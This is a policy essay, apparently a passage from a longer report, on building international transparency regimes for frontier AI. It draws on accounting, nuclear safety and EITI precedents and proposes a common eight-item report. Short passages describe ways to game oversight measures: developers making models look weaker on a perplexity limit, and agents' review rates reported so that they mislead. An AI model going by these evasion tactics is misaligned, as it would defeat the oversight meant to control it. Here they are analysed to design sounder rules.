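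The requests to the G20 fit neither game. In both, A is better off when B is strict, whatever A does, so a government worried only about its rivals would welcome strict rules abroad. Opposing those rules makes more sense if they also bind the government's own companies, as EU law binds OpenAI and Google. The requests are therefore fairly good evidence that protecting American firms is a separate motive from competing with China.

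China already requires companies to file before launch, regardless of what the US does, so its government evidently doesn't think that reporting to officials puts it at too great a disadvantage in the race. It is much less clear whether it would accept reports that foreigners can read. The filings are mostly confidential, so it is hard for an American official to estimate p.

The answer probably differs by subject. Large developers already publish much of what SB 53 requires, so k and g are likely to be small for frameworks, test summaries and incident reports, and assurance might be enough. A detailed account of training methods could help a rival build a better model, so g would be larger and each government would be tempted to let the other disclose first.

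### Strict rules can spread without an agreement

Companies can end up following a common standard even if their government refuses to adopt it. Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who named this the Brussels effect, argues that a jurisdiction's rules spread when its market is too large for companies to give up, when it has the will and capacity to enforce strict rules, and when companies can't easily move the regulated activity or make a separate version for each market.

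Foundation models meet the last condition fairly well, because training a separate model for Europe would cost far more than filling in a European form. The strongest evidence is DeepSeek's training-data summary for the EU, which is thin but can be read by anyone in Brazil or the US. DeepSeek produced it because of an EU market rule. The Hiroshima framework and the Seoul commitments did not lead the company to produce such a document.

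The effect is much weaker for private reporting. When a company sends its technical file to the AI Office, a regulator in Brazil learns nothing from it. Most of the EU's duties on general-purpose models involve private information, so the public disclosure rules, which are the most likely to spread, are the smallest part of the law. Models that a company uses only internally may not reach the European market.

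Companies can also leave part of a market. Meta's licence for Llama 4 does not grant rights to individuals or companies based in the EU, although people there can use products that others build with it. A developer is more likely to withhold a free model than one that earns it billions of euros in Europe.

Developers have some reason to want other governments to accept compliance with the strictest large market's rules. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California did not adopt that approach in SB 53, but the request suggests that OpenAI was more concerned about duplicate rules than about the Code.

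This could change the two-state example. If developers already comply with European rules, a matching American law adds less cost. With g = 3, lowering k from 2 to 0.5 makes strict rules better for A whatever B does. A gets 7.5 from strict rules rather than 7 from lax ones if B is strict, and 0.5 rather than 0 if B is lax. But the American law would also bring less benefit, because some of the information would already be public. The case for it would then depend more on enforcement and on disclosing facts that European law keeps private.

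## Could a shared international regime be built?

EU rules help people elsewhere only where they require public disclosure. A shared regime would require governments to agree to ask developers the same questions and to trust each other's checks. Governments have done this, with mixed results, for company accounts, nuclear power plants and payments for oil and minerals.

### Accounting: why the US kept its own rules

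In 1993 the carmaker Daimler-Benz became the first German company to list its shares in New York. For that year it reported a profit of 615 million marks under German rules and a loss of about 1.8 billion marks under American rules. Both figures followed the rules, but an investor could not use either to compare Daimler with a foreign competitor.

The International Accounting Standards Board, a private body in London, writes standards meant to make company accounts comparable across countries. The EU required its listed companies to use them from 2005, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require them for most listed companies. China has brought its own rules close to them. Governments hoped that adopting the standards would attract foreign capital, and companies could show the same accounts to investors in several countries.

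The US studied the international accounting standards for years but never adopted them for its own companies. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) finished their review in 2012 without recommending a switch. American companies would have paid for the change and gained little, because they could already raise money in the world's largest capital market. Many American laws and contracts also refer to the national rules, and there was little support for giving authority to a foreign body.

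The US and Europe settled for accepting each other's accounts. The SEC decided in 2007 that foreign companies could file under the international standards without converting their figures, and the EU recognised American accounts as equivalent a year later.

An outside auditor checks each company's accounts, and a public body inspects the auditors. For more than a decade, China prevented American inspectors from examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and by December the inspectors reported full access. This is encouraging for AI, where Chinese law also restricts what developers can give foreign authorities. But those companies badly wanted American investors, and DeepSeek may not need any foreign market as much.

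Common accounting rules did little without enforcement. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2013) measured how easily investors could trade shares before and after countries adopted international accounting standards (IFRS). Trading became easier only in five European countries that strengthened enforcement at about the same time.

Accounting also has advantages that AI disclosure lacks. Accounts can use money as a common unit, but there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is. Every financial transaction leaves a record with someone else, such as a bank or a supplier. Investors also reward companies for clear accounts, whereas authors and data workers have no comparable way to reward developers for disclosure.

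### Nuclear safety: governments question each other

The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which spread radioactive material across Europe and damaged public support for nuclear power around the world. It has been in force since 1996, and its members include the US, China and Russia. They gave up little sovereignty by joining, because the convention has no inspectors and no penalties.

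Every three years, each member government reports on how it keeps its civilian nuclear plants safe. The other members read the report, send written questions, and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. Many of the reports are public, but the discussions are confidential.

Most evidence on the effects of the Convention on Nuclear Safety comes from the officials who take part in it. In April 2010, the US Government Accountability Office reported that most of the member countries that answered its survey thought the convention had improved safety. In March 2011, three reactors melted down at Fukushima. The convention requires governments to separate nuclear regulation from promotion, yet Japan's regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan had undergone several reviews without fixing this, and created an independent regulator only after the accident.

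Members have also found it hard to raise the standard. Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have set stricter design goals for new plants and used them to guide upgrades to old ones. Members could not agree on it at a 2015 conference and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

Governments could question each other about AI in the same way, but companies would have less reason to be candid than nuclear operators do. AI developers compete for the same customers worldwide, whereas most power plants sell electricity locally, so an operator in France loses no customers by telling one in Korea about a faulty valve. Outsiders also may not know that a new AI model exists, while reactors are few, large and visible.

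### Oil and minerals: comparing two sets of records

In 2001 BP said it would publish what it paid the government of Angola. Angola's state oil company responded by threatening to cancel BP's contract. BP's competitors could see the risk of disclosing alone, which helps explain why companies supported the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which the British government launched in 2002. Countries joined partly to please lenders and aid donors, and more than 50 now take part.

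In the EITI's original design, companies report what they paid a government, the government reports what it received, and an independent administrator compares the two. If companies report $100 million and the treasury reports $92 million, someone has to explain the missing $8 million. A group of officials, companies and campaigners runs the process in each country. The EITI board assesses the results and can suspend members. It suspended Azerbaijan in 2017, and Azerbaijan then left. The US also withdrew that year.

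The initiative has been better at producing information than at changing what governments do with the money. Nigeria's reports showed that the state oil company had withheld billions of dollars from the treasury. But Sovacool and colleagues (2016) found that the first 16 countries to meet the standard mostly did no better on governance and economic measures than they had before, or than other countries did. Papyrakis, Rieger and Gilberthorpe (2017), however, linked membership to less corruption in mineral-rich countries. Both results are hard to interpret because countries choose whether to join.

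AI developers alone hold most of the relevant facts, so there is usually no second set of records to check their reports against. Compute is a partial exception. If a developer reports using 60 million chip-hours in a year and its cloud providers report selling it 75 million, an examiner can ask about the other 15 million. The developer may have used them to answer customers' requests instead of for training. The comparison would not work for Google, which runs its own data centres.

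### Five routes for AI

These precedents suggest several ways to build a regime for AI, and governments could combine them.

| Route | Who must act | What the public sees | What stays private | Who checks | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template | Regulators in several jurisdictions | The answers marked public | Technical details | Each regulator | Different laws and definitions |
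| Mutual recognition | Pairs of governments | Whatever the home country publishes | The home regulator's file | The home regulator | No federal reporting law in the US |
| Stronger Hiroshima framework | The G7 and the OECD | Answers about each model | An annex for auditors | Accredited auditors | Companies can leave, and Chinese ones cannot join |
| Treaty | Governments, including the US and China | National reports | Companies' files | Other governments | Consensus |
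| Company agreement | The leading developers | Agreed measures | Details of tests and methods | A shared evaluator | Companies can quit |

**A single template** would need the least diplomacy. Regulators could agree on a numbered list of questions, and each could require the answers its own law allows. A developer would write one file and mark which answers go to the public, the EU's AI Office or California. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* (Howell and Ifayemi, 2024) compared the documentation requirements in eight policy frameworks to see how well they fit together, so some of the groundwork exists.

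California and the EU could start building a shared regime without the US federal government. Ziosi expects how California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state. A federal law could also serve as a template. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) describes a bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, that would have the Federal Trade Commission decide what developers must report to the agency and what they must disclose to the public.

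**Mutual recognition** would let each country keep its own reporting form, as in accounting, but both sides need a trustworthy regulator. California can already accept some federal incident reports in place of its own, but the US has no general federal reporting law for the EU to recognise.

Three bills in Congress would each create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations to test models. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A foreign regulator might accept those auditors' findings if it could see how the auditors worked.

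Secrecy may prevent a shared international regime. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes an unpublished framework under which the Trump administration in effect licenses new models. Conner asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, British or European authorities would have to rely on American tests without being able to repeat them.

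**A stronger Hiroshima framework** would start from an existing questionnaire, but the G7 would have to add questions about individual models, pay someone to check the answers, and admit companies from China and other excluded countries. Governments could encourage filing by requiring a report from any developer that bids for a public contract, much as lenders and donors encouraged countries to join the EITI. The US, which is due to chair the G7 in 2027, has been asking other governments to avoid new oversight.

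### Britain's G20 plan

A treaty could follow the nuclear model. Each government would report on how it supervises its developers, and other governments would question it. China might find this easier to accept than direct reports from companies, because its officials already hold the companies' filings and could decide what to share. But every government might give a flattering account of itself.

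The closest current proposal is a G20 agreement on AI safety, which would probably not be binding. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to approve it when Britain hosts them in Manchester in 2027. Its principles include human control of AI, more transparency from companies about how they develop and run their models, and access for experts, according to 金融界's *英国首相警告AI发展已至“临界点”，拟推动G20达成全球监管协议* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the "Manchester Compact" would also call for incident reporting and independent safety checks.

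The G20 includes the US, China, the EU, India and Brazil, so it has the right members for a common standard. But it works by consensus, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that Britain needs the support of both the US and China. An agreement vague enough for every member to sign might add little to existing declarations.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is also putting the international agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. This avoids burdening only British companies. However, Britain will have no reporting law to offer as a model, and if the talks fail, it will have lost a year.

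### Can the companies agree among themselves?

American nuclear operators offer a hopeful precedent for **a company agreement**. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to inspect each plant and then rates it. The institute keeps the ratings private but shares them with the industry's insurer, which charges poorly rated plants more. The operators also know that a federal regulator can shut them down.

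AI companies have no such insurer, and their agreements so far contain few details. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes September's accord as self-regulation. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found "a variety of proposals without clear rules".

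OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

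Any industry limit on AI development needs a shared measure, so companies would have to agree on reporting first. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss. If a model's average loss per token is L, its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

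Even this simple measure needs careful definition. Suppose two companies test their models on the same passage of 1,000 characters.

| | Tokens | Average loss per token | Total loss | Perplexity | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 2.0 | 500 | 7.4 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 200 | 2.4 | 480 | 11.0 | 0.48 |

Model B predicted the passage better, since its total loss is lower, but it has the worse perplexity because it divides text into longer tokens. The companies could fix this by using the same passages and reporting loss per character.

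Kaplan's objection that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning would still apply even with better arithmetic. He also argued that perplexity is easy to game and that using it as a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and spend the rest of its compute on reinforcement learning. It could also exclude the kind of text used in the test from its training data, so that the model looked weaker than it was.

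These are strong objections to using perplexity alone as a limit. They matter less for a report that includes several measures, because developers have less reason to distort a number that does not restrict them. Kaplan has offered to work with OpenAI on the subject.

Competition law may be another obstacle. When rivals agree to limit how good their products are, regulators may treat the agreement as a cartel, even if its purpose is safety. An agreement to publish the same safety information carries much less legal risk. Neither kind of agreement would bind a developer that stayed out, so a few American companies could not create a global standard by themselves.

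### Using the channels investors already have

Companies already report to investors under rules that many countries share. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a July draft, would add AI to these reports without creating a new standard. It builds on international, European and other sustainability reporting standards, including two from the foundation that oversees the international accounting standards. Companies would report on governance, strategy, how they manage AI's effects and risks, and their measures and targets.

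This approach would bring AI into reports that boards approve and companies publish regularly. Allison-Hope and Wallace, who both work with Partnership on AI, want AI reports to use the same methods and categories every year so readers can follow a company over time and compare it with others.

But the recommendations apply to whole companies, not individual models. They use existing definitions of material information, and the draft tells companies to disregard any requirement that would produce immaterial information. That keeps reports short, but the company is the first to judge what is material. It might reasonably decide that one model's test results do not matter to investors, even though they matter a great deal to a hospital.

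*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes stronger rules for the US. Companies would report material AI incidents promptly on the form they already use for major events and add a section on AI to their annual report. More large private companies would also have to report publicly. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has urged the agency to resist "prescriptive disclosure requirements for every 'new thing'" (Crowell & Moring, *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*).

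### Reporting on AI that builds AI

In October 2026, DiMolfetta reported, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed disclosures modeled on investor reporting to track how companies use AI to develop new models. The plan followed ARI's detailed August scheme, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026).

Under the August scheme, covered developers would file a report every quarter and another within four business days of discovering a major change. The reports would include measures that an examiner can check, such as the share of compute used for work that AI does autonomously and the share of AI output that people review.

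The choice of measure matters, as the review rate shows. Suppose AI agents make 200,000 changes to a company's code in one quarter and staff examine 10,000 of them, or 5%. The next quarter the agents make 600,000 changes and staff again examine 10,000. The company could truthfully report that it does as much human review as before, even though the share of changes reviewed has fallen to 1.7%.

Most of the filings would be confidential. The public would get summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, and a yearly government report that combines the companies' figures. Because there are only a handful of developers, officials would have trouble making the combined figures informative without revealing any one company's data. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* generally favours public disclosure on this subject so that outside researchers can use the information, with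 exceptions for particularly sensitive material.

ARI's plan for verification is more developed than most. Government examiners would first check every covered developer themselves. Private verifiers could later take over some of the work, but developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could depend too heavily on one client. In the final phase, the government would choose one of the two verifiers for each type of risk. This addresses the problem of developers usually choosing who evaluates them. The plan would also be expensive. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models.

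ARI's plan covers only the US, but in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the statement. The act would have CAISI track how AI systems do research on their successors.

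### A minimum common report

A common report could begin with eight items. The last three columns show what the EU, California and the Hiroshima framework already require. Several EU duties apply only to models with systemic risk, and some details come from the voluntary Code of Practice.

| Item | For the public | For regulators only | EU | California | Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model version, release date and intended uses | All of it | Versions used only internally | Private | Public | No |
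| 2. Training compute | A range | Exact figure and method | Private | No | No |
| 3. Training data | Main sources and types | Full records | Public | Public | Practices and links |
| 4. Tests for dangerous capabilities | Methods and results | Details that would help an attacker | Private | Public summary | Practices only |
| 5. Safety framework | Thresholds and every change | Security details | Mostly private | Public | Practices only |
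| 6. Serious incidents | What happened and what the company fixed, after a delay | Full report at once | Private | Private | Practices only |
| 7. Outside checks | Who tested, with what access and who paid | Full findings | Mostly private | Public in part | Practices only |
| 8. AI used to build AI | Share of its work that people review | Quarterly figures | No clear duty | Private, on risks only | No |

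A large developer covered by both EU and Californian law must already prepare some material on the first seven items, so the common report would add few new subjects. Its main benefits would be shared definitions and more published information, especially on compute, incidents and outside checks. China's regulator also collects information about training data and test results, though the tests cover different dangers.

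For compute, every developer would count all stages of training, including the training of any earlier model whose weights the new model started from. It could publish the total as a range, such as 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations, which would include Nesov's estimate of 7 × 10^25 for a Claude Opus model. Readers would know which legal thresholds the model had passed, but competitors would learn little about how Anthropic trained it.

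Test results need the most detail. Suppose two developers each report that their model solved 40% of the tasks in a virology test. One gave its model a single attempt at each task, while the other allowed ten and counted any success. If all tasks are equally hard and attempts are independent, the second model's chance of success on one attempt is p, where

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.4, so p ≈ 0.05.

The first model is about eight times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, although the published scores are the same. A common form would need fields for the number of attempts, the version tested, and whether its safeguards were on.

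Governments would also have to agree on which developers must report. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would combine thresholds for compute, cost, test performance, revenue and research spending, and exempt small companies. ARI would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than that. A better rule might use spending to identify the companies and require a report on each of their models above 10^25 operations. Universities and small developers would stay exempt, and a company could not avoid reporting on a strong model by training it efficiently.

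### Would the minimum become a ceiling?

Critics can argue that a common minimum might reduce disclosure in three ways. A government could use it to cancel stricter local laws, companies that publish more could cut back to the required level, and diplomats could set the level low and then never raise it.

The first is a choice for legislators. ARI would let a company's federal compliance count for a state requirement only if the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. States could still go further. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills, none of which would override stronger state laws, and call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". An international agreement could include a similar clause.

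Companies might well disclose less under a common minimum, particularly facts they publish only to look better than a competitor. But leading developers have already withdrawn information about data and compute, even though no common minimum exists. A required report would at least stop them from withdrawing those eight items, and it would help readers most with companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, which disclose little now.

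The nuclear convention ran into the third danger when its members could not agree on a binding amendment even after Fukushima. The EITI did better, revising its standard several times. It now expects countries to disclose who ultimately owns the companies involved and to publish new contracts. Its board can change the standard without every country ratifying a new treaty.

ARI would go further, with a regular review of safety standards that could raise the level of protection but never lower it. That rule works less well for a list of questions. If regulators can only add questions, the report will grow until few people read it, and some questions will concern methods developers no longer use. Regulators should be able to replace an outdated measure, such as compute, with a better one, as long as readers can still learn what the old one was meant to show.

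A one-way rule could also discourage good practice. ARI's regulator would look at the strongest measures companies have shown to be feasible when setting the next minimum, so a developer might hide a good but expensive safeguard to avoid having to keep it forever. But it might instead publish the safeguard so that its competitors have to pay for it too.
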